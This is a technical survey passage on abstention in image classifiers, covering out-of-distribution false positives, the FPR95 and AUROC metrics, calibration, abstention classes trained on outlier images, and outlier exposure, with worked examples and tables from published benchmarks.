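# Abstention in image classifiers: its effect on out-of-distribution false positives, calibration and accuracy

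## What an out-of-distribution false positive is, and how abstention is measured

Abstention, in image classification, means that a classifier may decline to label an image. An ordinary classifier assigns one of K known classes to every image it receives, even if the image shows something else or is only noise. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that classifies certain kinds of skin lesion. If the model is given an image of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, it still outputs one of its lesion types. An out-of-distribution (OOD) false positive occurs when a system accepts an image that belongs to none of its known classes and labels it as one of them.

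Abstention methods are mostly meant to reduce out-of-distribution false positives, but they also affect familiar images. A system that refuses to label doubtful images will usually make fewer mistakes on the images it does label, but it will also refuse some that it would have labelled correctly. Whether abstention "improves accuracy" can therefore depend on whether accuracy is measured on all images or only on those the system labels.

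### From logits to a forced choice

For each image, the last layer of a neural network outputs K numbers, one per class, known as logits. They can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all K known classes. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. For example, if the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

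The division makes the probabilities of the known classes sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Each probability is therefore conditional on the image showing one of those classes. If the image shows a cat, a dog or a horse, the probability that it shows a cat is 66.5%. A photograph of an aeroplane doesn't meet this condition, but the classifier still computes the probabilities in the same way.

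Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits and uses only the gaps between them. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, even though three strongly negative scores could be read as evidence against all three classes. An image that looks like neither a cat nor a dog can still produce a wide gap if it happens to contain some feature that separates cats from dogs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, base their criticism of the field on the difference between uncertainty about which known class is correct and uncertainty about whether any of them is. Softmax probabilities address only the first kind. For example, they trained LeNet-5, a small network, to tell automobiles from trucks and then tested it on pictures of dogs. Its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks,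 so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

### Which images count as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) image comes from the same distribution as the training images and belongs to a known class. For the purpose of false positives, an OOD image is one that belongs to no known class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of OOD detection methods, formally requires an OOD distribution to have nearly all its probability mass in regions where the reference distribution has almost none. A car is OOD for an animal classifier because its data contains no car images labelled "car".

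Some authors use "out-of-distribution" more broadly, for any departure from the training data. This includes covariate shift, where the images look different but their correct labels stay the same, such as when they are blurred, taken with a new camera, or drawn as cartoons instead of photographed. Because the labels don't change, Zhang and colleagues count such images as ID and treat rejecting them as a false alarm. This matters in practice because a rule that rejects any unusual-looking image will catch some unknown classes but also reject many blurry images of known ones.

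OOD images also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. Researchers call the closer ones near-OOD and the rest far-OOD, but they don't all divide them the same way. In the first *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined near-OOD sets as differing from the ID set only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as also differing visibly in style or domain. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the later edition divides the test sets by image content. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects, and the far-OOD sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not find a clear semantic boundary, so they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

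This means that the ImageNet gap between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly a result of the grouping, and that far-OOD images are not necessarily easier to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, the simplest confidence score separated ID images from near-OOD images slightly better than from far-OOD images. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to the word "near" because covariate shifts are even closer to the training data, and OOD benchmarks mostly leave them out.

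Test sets also need cleaning. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet that overlapped with CIFAR classes, and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365. If these images had stayed in, a detector's correct decisions to accept them would have been counted as false positives.

### A threshold on confidence

The simplest way to make a classifier abstain, without changing the network, is to use the highest of its K softmax probabilities as a measure of confidence and reject the image when that value is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced this maximum softmax probability (MSP) method as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *Igeood* (2022) gives the rule as flagging an image as OOD if its MSP is at or below a threshold δ and accepting it otherwise.

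The rule depends on ranking. It works if ID images tend to score higher than OOD images, which they do on average. An MSP of 90% does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe softmax probability as "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation", since networks often give high values to images they misclassify and to OOD images.

Because nobody knows which OOD images a classifier will meet in deployment, δ is usually set using ID images. The usual method computes the MSP of each image in an ID validation set that was not used in training, then sets δ so that 95% of them pass. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) set equivalent thresholds for six measures of uncertainty. It split ImageNet by visual similarity into 266 classes for training and another 266 to serve as OOD classes. The best measure was the entropy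 of the softmax probabilities, which reflects how evenly they spread over the classes. With it, a standard ResNet-50 network accepted about 94% of ID test images, close to the 95% target, but it rejected only about 38% of the OOD images and assigned labels to the other 62%.

Li and colleagues found much the same in a broader test. They tested 14 models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. Some of the models had been pre-trained on far larger datasets. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which uses classes from the full ImageNet that do not overlap with the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K; Textures; and iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. Three related scores, the highest raw logit, the entropy and the "energy" score (a logarithm of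 the summed exponentials of the logits), each accepted more than 60% on average.

The average over three test sets depends on which sets are chosen, and ImageNet-OOD is a hard one. Under MSP, the ResNet-50 in this comparison accepted most of the unfamiliar images in each set: 77.4% for ImageNet-OOD, 70.3% for iNaturalist and 66.2% for Textures.

The false positives depend partly on the ID images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, and the network spreads its probability over the plausible labels. Li and colleagues found markedly higher uncertainty on such images than on other ID images, and confidence scores could barely distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD images. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must be low enough to accept many of these, so it also accepts OOD images with middling confidence.

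### FPR95, in two versions

The figures of 66.5% and "over 60%" are values of FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is among the most common metrics in this literature. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) defines it as the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, and Li and colleagues use it the same way. Lower values are better. This version treats ID images as the "positive" class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts.

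Other papers treat OOD images as the positive class. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) do this with a network trained to have an extra output for "none of these". A false positive is then an ID image wrongly flagged as OOD, and FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Both versions are called FPR95, and lower is better in both, so a reader can easily compare them without noticing that they measure different errors.

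The two versions of FPR95 can differ greatly for a single detector. Suppose 90 of 100 ID images have an MSP of 0.9, the other 10 are ambiguous and have an MSP of 0.3, and all 100 OOD images have an MSP of 0.5. To accept 95 of the ID images, the threshold must drop to 0.3, which lets every OOD image through and gives an FPR95 of 100%. To catch 95 of the OOD images, the threshold only has to be just above 0.5, which rejects the 10 ambiguous ID images and gives an FPR95 of 10%. Both numbers are correct, but the first describes a system that must rarely reject ID images, and the second describes one that must rarely accept OOD images.

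Papers still differ on whether FPR95 treats in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) images as the positive class. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that use each convention and notes that they cite one another but switch conventions without saying so. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported other metrics both ways, with each class in turn as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count the first OpenOOD benchmark among the works that treat ID as positive, while Zhang and colleagues state that version 1.5 treats OOD as positive. A recent paper, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), treats ID as positive. Converting one value into the other requires the detector's full curve of error rates, so a quoted FPR95 needs to specify whether it is the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID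 images are accepted, or the share of ID images rejected when 95% of OOD images are rejected.

### AUROC, and what a threshold-free number leaves out

AUROC, the other standard metric, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies across its full range. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image gets a higher acceptance score than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score does not change AUROC, which makes it safer than FPR95 to compare across papers. In the example with the 10 ambiguous images, AUROC is 90% under either convention.

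On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC for MSP of 76.0% on near-OOD sets and 85.2% on far-OOD sets. A classifier with an AUROC this high can still produce many false positives. The ResNet-50 of Belghazi and Lopez-Paz that accepted 62% of unknown-class images had an AUROC of about 87%. AUROC averages over all operating points, including many that no one would choose, whereas a deployed system runs at one.

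Benchmarks score each pair of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) sets separately. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that papers often change the threshold from pair to pair, as if the operator knew in advance which kind of OOD image to expect. They tested ODIN on a network with CIFAR-10 as its ID set. ODIN is a detector that adjusts the input image slightly and applies temperature scaling (division of all logits by a constant) before it reads off the maximum softmax probability. With one threshold fixed so that 95% of ID images passed, ODIN accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images, 11.4% of LSUN scenes and 50.9% of house-number images. A threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for the unknown OOD data cut the share of house-number images accepted to 17.0%, but it rejected 19.6% of ID images, about four times as many as before.

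They advise tuning the threshold on ID data, or on a separate OOD validation set not used in the final test, and then using the same threshold everywhere. They also propose a metric, the area under the threshold curve, which averages both error rates over all thresholds and so favours detectors whose scores leave a wide gap between ID and OOD images. They acknowledge that this metric pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which may make them less reliable as probabilities.

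### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Whether a score can serve as a probability is the question of calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, among all images to which it assigns 80% confidence, it is right on 80%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the test images into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

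ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of images in bin i, and n is the total number of images. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz use 15 bins of equal width. A bin that holds a tenth of the images, with 90% average confidence and 70% of answers correct, adds 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.02.

Researchers normally compute ECE only on ID images, so a low ECE does not show that a classifier's confidence is appropriate on OOD images. None of the K classes is correct for an OOD image, so any confidence in a label for it is too high. The ResNet-50 that labelled 62% of unknown-class images had an ECE of about 0.05 on known-class images.

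At a given confidence threshold, coverage is the share of images the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging selective risk over all thresholds, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC); lower is better.

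Suppose a classifier labels five images and, in order of falling confidence, gets them right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk, which is the fraction of answered images it gets wrong, is 0 if it answers only the most confident one, 0 for the top two, 1/3 for the top three, 1/4 for the top four and 2/5 for all five. The average of these risks is 0.197. If the two errors had ranked last, the average would have been 0.13. Even this best ranking can't bring the average to zero, because the classifier still gets two images wrong.

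AURC thus measures the quality of both the classifier and its confidence, which Jaeger and colleagues consider desirable. The alternative is an AUROC computed between a classifier's correct and incorrect answers. They point out that this AUROC can rise when training damages the classifier, if the added errors are easy to spot, whereas AURC penalizes those errors.

There is a related objection to judging detectors only by how well they separate in-distribution (ID) images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Under that protocol, an ID image that the classifier mislabels counts as one to keep, so rejecting it counts as a false alarm, even though the rejection helps anyone who has to act on the label.

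### Several accuracies from one test

Accuracy can mean more than one thing when a classifier is able to abstain. Raw accuracy is the share of all in-distribution (ID) images for which the highest-scoring known class is correct, with abstention switched off. In a test with 800 ID images and 200 out-of-distribution (OOD) images, a classifier that labels 752 of the ID images correctly has a raw accuracy of 94%.

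With a threshold added, the system rejects 40 ID images, 20 that the classifier had labeled correctly and 20 that it had mislabeled. It also rejects 140 of the 200 OOD images and accepts the other 60. It labels the remaining 820 images, 760 of them ID, and 732 of these 820 labels are correct.

| Measure | Without abstention | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy on ID images | 752 / 800 = 94.0% | 752 / 800 = 94.0% |
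| Accuracy on ID images, rejections counted as errors | 752 / 800 = 94.0% | 732 / 800 = 91.5% |
| Accuracy on accepted ID images | 752 / 800 = 94.0% | 732 / 760 = 96.3% |
| Accuracy on everything accepted | 752 / 1,000 = 75.2% | 732 / 820 = 89.3% |

The same threshold on the same classifier leaves accuracy unchanged, lowers it by 2.5 points, or raises it by 2.3 or 14.1 points, depending on how accuracy is calculated. The other metrics follow from the same counts. The system accepts exactly 95% of ID images, so its FPR95, measured as the share of OOD images accepted, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Across all images, coverage is 82% and selective risk is 10.7%; on ID images alone, they are 95% and 3.7%. These counts don't give the reversed FPR95, which requires a threshold that rejects 95% of OOD images, because this one rejects only 70%.

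The directions of change in the example hold generally. A threshold applied after training cannot change raw accuracy, because it never changes which known class scores highest. Zhang and colleagues' results table lists the same ID accuracy on ImageNet-1K, 76.18%, for every method that only rescores the finished network. Raw accuracy can change only if the network itself changes. Counting rejections as errors can never raise accuracy.

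Accuracy on accepted ID images rises exactly when errors are more common among rejected ID images than among all ID images. Here, half of the rejected ID images were errors, compared with 6% of all ID images. If the system had rejected 5% of ID images at random, accuracy on the rest would have stayed at about 94%.

Accuracy on all accepted images, by contrast, depends on how many OOD images the tester includes. If that number rises from 200 to 800 with the same classifier and threshold, the system accepts 240 of them, and accuracy on accepted images falls from 89.3% to 73.2%. Accuracy without abstention on this larger test set is 47.0%, so the gain from abstaining nearly doubles, to 26 points, although the system handles each kind of image as before.

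## Adding an abstention class trained on outlier images

An abstention class gives a classifier with K known classes one more output, number K+1, which stands for "none of these". The network learns when to use it by training on outlier images, which belong to none of the known classes. By contrast, a threshold on softmax confidence uses only the outputs for the K known classes.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, describe the method as an extension of one that Ofer Matan and colleagues applied to handwritten characters in 1990. Matan's group added a constant to the denominator of the softmax, which lowered every class probability when all the logits were small. The constant acted as a "none of the above" score that was the same for every image. An abstention class replaces it with a score that the network computes for each image. Object detectors have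 long had such a class, because many of the image regions they examine contain only background.

### From outlier images to a rejection

The developer first collects outlier images and gives all of them the label K+1, whatever they show. For a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, pictures of aeroplanes, teapots and frogs would all go into class 4. The network then trains on the familiar images and the outliers together, with ordinary cross-entropy as the loss:

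L = −(1/N) · [ Σ_ID log p(yₙ | xₙ) + Σ_outliers log p(K+1 | xₙ) ]

Here xₙ is a training image, yₙ is its label, and N is the number of training images of both kinds. The loss on an image is small when the network assigns its label a high probability. An outlier adds 0.19 to the sum if the network assigns class K+1 a probability of 83%, and 4.6 if it assigns 1%.

All K+1 outputs share one softmax, so any probability that goes to the abstention class comes out of the known classes. In the earlier example, the cat, dog and horse logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave cat a probability of 66.5%. If we add an abstention logit of 4, the three classes get 11%, 4% and 2%, and the other 83% goes to "none of these". The overall level of the known-class logits now also matters. With an abstention logit of 0, known-class logits of −8, −9 and −10 get only about 0.05% of the probability between them.

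At test time, the system rejects an image if p(K+1 | x) is above a threshold, and otherwise assigns the known class with the highest probability. A developer can choose the threshold using ID validation images, as with MSP, or use no threshold and reject an image whenever class K+1 has the highest probability.

### What the extra output estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the output that minimises this loss when data is unlimited and the network can represent any function. Suppose that, of all the training images that look like a certain image x, 70% are outliers and 30% are cats. The average loss on them is −0.7 log p(K+1 | x) − 0.3 log p(cat | x). It is smallest when the two outputs are exactly 0.7 and 0.3, so the best K+1 output is the share of outliers among training images like x. By Bayes' rule, that share is:

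p(K+1 | x) = p(o) p(x | o) / [ p(i) p(x | i) + p(o) p(x | o) ]

Here i is the in-distribution set and o is the outlier set. p(o) is the fraction of training images that are outliers, p(i) is the remaining fraction, and p(x | o) and p(x | i) are the densities of the two sets at x. The output is therefore the probability that an image x drawn from the training mixture came from the outlier set.

The optimal K+1 output depends on how many outliers the developer collected. With 50,000 ID images, an image equally typical of the ID and outlier sets has an optimal K+1 output of 2/3 if there are 100,000 outliers, 1/2 if there are 50,000, and 1/11 if there are 5,000. A developer who rejects images when K+1 passes 50% will therefore get very different systems from these three training sets. However, the ranking of images by K+1 output stays the same, because changing the mixture multiplies the odds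 p(K+1 | x) / (1 − p(K+1 | x)) by the same constant for every image. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that scores that rank images identically have the same AUROC and FPR95, so in the ideal case the number of outliers affects neither metric.

The choice of outliers matters because the formula compares x with one particular outlier set, and an OOD image in deployment may resemble nothing in it. If neither the ID set nor the outlier set has any density at x, the formula gives 0/0, and training has set no target for that image. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend outliers that cover the whole space of possible images. Coverage alone is not enough, though. Uniform noise covers the whole space, but a network that learns to tell ID images from noise learns a score equivalent to the density of the ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect such a score to be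 very informative about photographs of other classes.

The optimal outputs for the known classes follow from the same reasoning:

p(k | x) = p(i | x) · p(k | x, i)

The factor p(k | x, i) is what an ideal K-class classifier would output. Adding an abstention class multiplies all of these probabilities by the same number, so in the ideal case the highest-scoring known class does not change and raw accuracy stays the same. Real networks have limited data and use the same features for classifying and abstaining, so their accuracy can rise or fall.

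There are two natural scores for deciding whether to accept an image, and they can rank images differently. One is 1 − p(K+1 | x). The other is the highest known-class probability, as in MSP but with the abstention class included in the softmax. Suppose one image gets 48% for cat, 48% for dog and 4% for "none of these", and another gets 60% for cat and 40% for "none of these". The first score is higher for the cat-or-dog image (96% against 60%), while the second is higher for the other image (60% against 48%).

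If the OOD test images come from the same distribution as the training outliers, 1 − p(K+1 | x) is the optimal score. The highest known-class probability is biased in that case, because it is also low for familiar images that are ambiguous between two known classes. But it depends less on the choice of outliers, because it is high only if the network is also confident about one class. These results hold at the ideal optimum, which training may approach very slowly or not at all.

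### The dispute over a single class

Dhamija and colleagues doubted that a single class could represent everything unfamiliar. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then computes the logits from them. With an abstention class, training has to gather the features of all outliers in one region, even those that resemble a known class. If the known classes are digits and the outliers are letters, for instance, the network must place the letter O with the other letters and away from the zeros, although it looks much like a zero. The method also relies on other kinds of unfamiliar images landing in the same region, which training does not guarantee.

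Researchers trained a small network with only two features per image, so that they could plot where images unlike any in the training set fell. The known classes were the ten MNIST digits, and the outliers were handwritten Latin letters. They then tested the network on characters from Devanagari, a script used for Hindi, which had been in neither set. Most of these characters fell in the abstention class's region, but many others fell among the digits, and the network gave some of those a high probability of being a particular digit.

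Dhamija and colleagues proposed two losses without an extra class. The entropic open-set loss trains the ten-class network to give an outlier equal probability for every class. The Objectosphere loss adds a penalty that pulls an outlier's features towards zero and pushes those of known images above a minimum length. If the logits are weighted sums of the features, with no constant term, then features of zero give every class the same logit and therefore the same probability. An outlier's features may still point in the same direction as those of a known class, as long as they are small. Ordinary training already produces some difference in length, as the plain network's features averaged about 95 in length on digits and 32 on unfamiliar characters.

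"Reducing Network Agnostophobia" compared the methods by correct classification rate, the share of ID images that are accepted and classified correctly, at thresholds that accept a fixed share of OOD images. When 1% of the Devanagari characters were accepted, the rate was 7.8% for a plain softmax network, 75.3% for the abstention class, 95.8% for the entropic loss and 96.6% for Objectosphere.

The case against the abstention class was much weaker on photographs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as outliers, and tested on the other half and on images of house numbers. With 1% of OOD images accepted, the correct classification rate on the CIFAR-100 test was 23.4% for plain softmax, 34.3% for the abstention class and 35.0% for the entropic loss. On house numbers, the abstention class reached 48.0%, plain softmax 46.0% and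 the entropic loss 42.8%. Only a version of Objectosphere that multiplies each probability by the length of the feature vector had a clear lead on both test sets, with 43.3% and 54.5%. This ResNet-18 had 1,024 features per image, so it presumably had far more room for a separate region of outliers than the network with two features.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached the opposite recommendation by examining how classifiers behave far from the training data. They studied a method by Kimin Lee and colleagues that generates outliers close to the edges of the known classes and trains the network to assign equal probability to every known class for these outliers, in the hope that the network would also have low confidence on everything beyond those edges.

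A network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input. Some of these regions extend to infinity. Along a straight line into one of them, each logit eventually changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate ends up exceeding the others by a growing margin.

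Suppose two classes have logits of 2t and 1.9t at distance t along such a line. At t = 10 the gap is 1, and the leading class gets 73% of the probability the two share. At t = 100 the gap is 10, and the leading class gets more than 99.99%. The probabilities stay balanced only if the logits of at least two classes tie for the fastest growth, and training does not force such a tie in every outer region.

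A network with an abstention class can still be highly confident far from the data, but that confidence may be in the abstention class rather than a known class. If the abstention class, K+1, has the highest rate in every outer region, the network rejects inputs with increasing confidence as they move away from the data. Vernekar and colleagues argue that training on outliers that surround the known classes makes this outcome likely, but acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed.

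Their evidence came from points on a plane. Each of two known classes was a round cloud of points, with centres at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and the training outliers lay close around the clouds. The test points came from a square reaching 50 units from the origin in each direction. The classifier trained to give outliers equal probabilities for both classes was highly confident on many points far from the clouds, while the one with an abstention class rejected them. When the training outliers came from the whole square instead, both methods worked and neither was clearly better.

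Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image lies infinitely far from the training data, and Vernekar and colleagues state that the theoretical result does not apply directly to images. A network can still become very confident within those bounds, but whether it does has to be tested. Lee's group had tried an abstention class and found it worse. Vernekar and colleagues suggested that this was because the outliers Lee's group generated didn't surround the known classes properly. When they trained the same kind of generator on their two-dimensional points, its outliers covered only part of the boundary.

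### The first broad test

In 2021, Thulasidasan and colleagues ran the first broad test of an abstention class on standard OOD benchmarks, using a large and varied outlier set instead of generated outliers. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID sets and added 100,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, as class K+1. They did not curate these outliers, so some may have shown known classes. They used ResNet-34 in some comparisons and Wide ResNets in others, and averaged the results over five training runs.

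They named the result the deep abstaining classifier. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues had already used that name in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning using Abstention* (2019) for a different method, which lets a network abstain during training on confusing images, such as those with wrong labels.

The table gives their FPR95 for plain softmax thresholding, a deep ensemble of five networks, and the abstention class, all with ResNet-34. FPR95 here is the share of ID images rejected, not the share of OOD images accepted.

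| ID set | OOD test set | Softmax threshold | Ensemble of five | Abstention class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 19.2% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 26.2% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 24.6% | 25.0% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 35.6% | 32.5% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 37.3% | 38.6% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 scenes | 55.2% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
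| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 55.3% | 47.6% | 40.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the abstention class nearly eliminated false rejections of ID images. The next-best method across the test sets was SWAG, which averages the predictions of 30 networks sampled around the end of a training run. It rejected 9.6% to 13.0% of ID images, depending on the test set.

The weak case is CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where the system has to reject two in five familiar images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The abstention class leads the ensemble by 7.1 points on this measure, which is less than its standard deviation of 8.3 points across runs. In another table, Thulasidasan and colleagues treat a competitor within one standard deviation as equivalent, and by that rule the ensemble did as well. The advantage is clearer in AUROC, which is 87.7% for the abstention class, 82.4% for the ensemble and 78.5%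 for softmax. The outliers may have helped less here because house numbers look little like web photographs.

They also compared the abstention class with the Mahalanobis detector, which scores an image by how far its features lie from the average features of each known class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the detector's FPR95 was 29.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 43.4% on LSUN, against 12.1% and 7.1% for the abstention class. The detector's figures come from the paper that introduced it. If that paper used the other version of FPR95, the size of the gap means little. Thulasidasan and colleagues did make the comparison fairer by choosing results from a detector that hadn't been tuned on the OOD test sets.

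The comparison with OpenMax is more reliable because the researchers re-implemented OpenMax themselves. OpenMax fits a statistical model to the distances between the features of training images and their class average, then uses the model to estimate a logit for "unknown". On CIFAR-100, OpenMax had an FPR95 of 53.2% for images of house numbers and 50.7% for Places365, compared with 41.3% and 30.5% for the abstention class.

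Some of the figures may be unreliable. For CIFAR-100, softmax and temperature scaling have identical FPR95 values and standard deviations, as do entropy and mixup, a method that trains on blends of images. The AUROC values of these methods differ, so somebody probably copied two columns by mistake, and the softmax column above could be one of them. The ensemble's figures don't have this problem. A table for a text-classification task also repeats the FPR95 values from CIFAR-10 exactly. For CIFAR-10 against Places365, one table gives the abstention class an FPR95 of 0.84% and another gives 0.00%. These problems could not reverse the large differences on CIFAR-10, but they make small differences hard to trust.

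A more basic limit of this comparison is that the softmax threshold, the ensemble and the other uncertainty methods were not trained on outliers. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge this and say the extra data gave their method a significant advantage. The experiments therefore show that training with 100,000 outliers and an extra class beats methods that use neither, but they can't separate the effect of the class from that of the outliers. In a separate comparison, the abstention class often did better than outlier exposure, which also trains on outliers.

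The main text also reports neither accuracy on ID images nor calibration error. A drop of several points in raw accuracy would not appear in its tables, since FPR95 and AUROC depend only on which images the system accepts. The practical advantages are clearer. Testing an image takes one pass through the network, while the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN also compute a gradient to adjust the image. There is also no weight on the outlier loss to tune.

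### Seen and unseen outlier classes on ImageNet

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy on larger photographs. It compares ResNet-50 networks trained with and without an abstention class, using the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The known, outlier and unseen classes follow three divisions of ImageNet introduced in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022).

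Each division has two OOD test sets. One contains new photographs of the outlier classes used in training, and the other contains classes that did not appear in training. Both the plain network and the one with an abstention class accept an image if its highest known-class probability exceeds a threshold. The table gives the correct classification rate when that threshold lets through 10% of OOD images, first for the plain network and then for the one with an abstention class.

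| Known classes | Outlier classes | Unseen classes | Rate, outlier classes | Rate, unseen classes | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Other four-legged animals | Devices, vehicles, food | 44.1% → 61.9% | 55.0% → 54.7% | 67.8% → 66.6% |
| Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 33.9% → 46.8% | 44.0% → 39.7% | 68.3% → 65.6% |
| Mixed categories | Similar categories | Similar categories | 43.3% → 55.8% | 54.0% → 54.9% | 77.7% → 77.5% |

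The abstention class adds 12 to 18 points when the OOD images belong to the outlier classes. On unseen classes, the change ranges from a loss of about four points to a gain of one. Raw accuracy falls by 0.2 to 2.7 points in all three divisions. Bisgin and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smallest of these differences may be noise.

Results for unseen classes are more mixed at stricter thresholds. When only 1% of OOD images are accepted, the rate rises from 31.9% to 36.5% in the dog division and falls from 18.9% to 14.7% in the hunting-dog division. In the mixed division, no threshold could limit the plain network to 1%, because it gave too many unseen images a probability indistinguishable from 100%. The network with an abstention class met that limit with a rate of 24.1%.

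A plain network can sometimes do better on unseen classes with a different score. In the dog division, thresholding the highest raw logit instead of the highest probability raised the plain network's rate from 55.0% to 65.6% at the 10% setting, without requiring outliers. The abstention class reached 54.7%. The raw logit's advantage disappeared in the mixed division, where the unseen classes resemble the known ones and it gave 51.9%.

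Raw logits also help show where the abstention class's gain comes from, because the highest known-class logit is computed without the K+1 output. In the dog division, the abstention class raised AUROC on images of the outlier classes from 78.1% to 95.7% when the score was the highest probability, but only from 86.0% to 87.7% when it was the highest logit. Most of the improvement there seems to come from the new output rather than from better features for the known classes. In the mixed division, AUROC rose by about ten points with either score, so the known-class logits must have become better at separating known-class images from outlier images.

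Unlike Thulasidasan and colleagues, Bisgin and colleagues never threshold the K+1 output directly. They argue that it adds no new information, because a high value already forces every known-class probability down. This isn't quite right, as the cat-or-dog example shows. When the highest known-class probability is 50%, the other 50% may be on a second known class, as with a familiar but ambiguous image, or on K+1. Only the K+1 output distinguishes the two cases. Thresholding it might have given better results on the outlier classes, where Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis favours it. The same analysis gives less reason to expect an improvement on unseen classes, since the K+1 score depends more heavily on the choice of outliers.

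The weight given to outliers in training also matters. The outliers outnumbered the images of any single known class, so Bisgin and colleagues weighted the loss to make each of the K+1 classes contribute equally. With 100 known classes, the outliers get about 1% of the total weight. By the formula for the optimum, an image equally typical of the known images and the outliers would then get a K+1 output of about 1%, which barely lowers its known-class probabilities. Bisgin and colleagues did not use these weights with the entropic open-set loss, which did better on most measures with the same outliers, so part of its lead may come from the weighting. They expected that a network trained without these class weights would learn little beyond the abstention class, and they left intermediate weights for later work.

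## Training on outliers without an extra class, and how the methods compare

A classifier can also be trained on outlier images without a "none of these" output. The entropic open-set loss does this by training the classifier to give every known class an equal probability on outliers. In 2018, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed outlier exposure (OE), which applies the same target to a large and varied collection of real images.

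### Outlier exposure

OE keeps the usual loss on ID images and adds a second term for outliers:

L = mean over ID images of [−log p(y | x)] + λ · mean over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x)]

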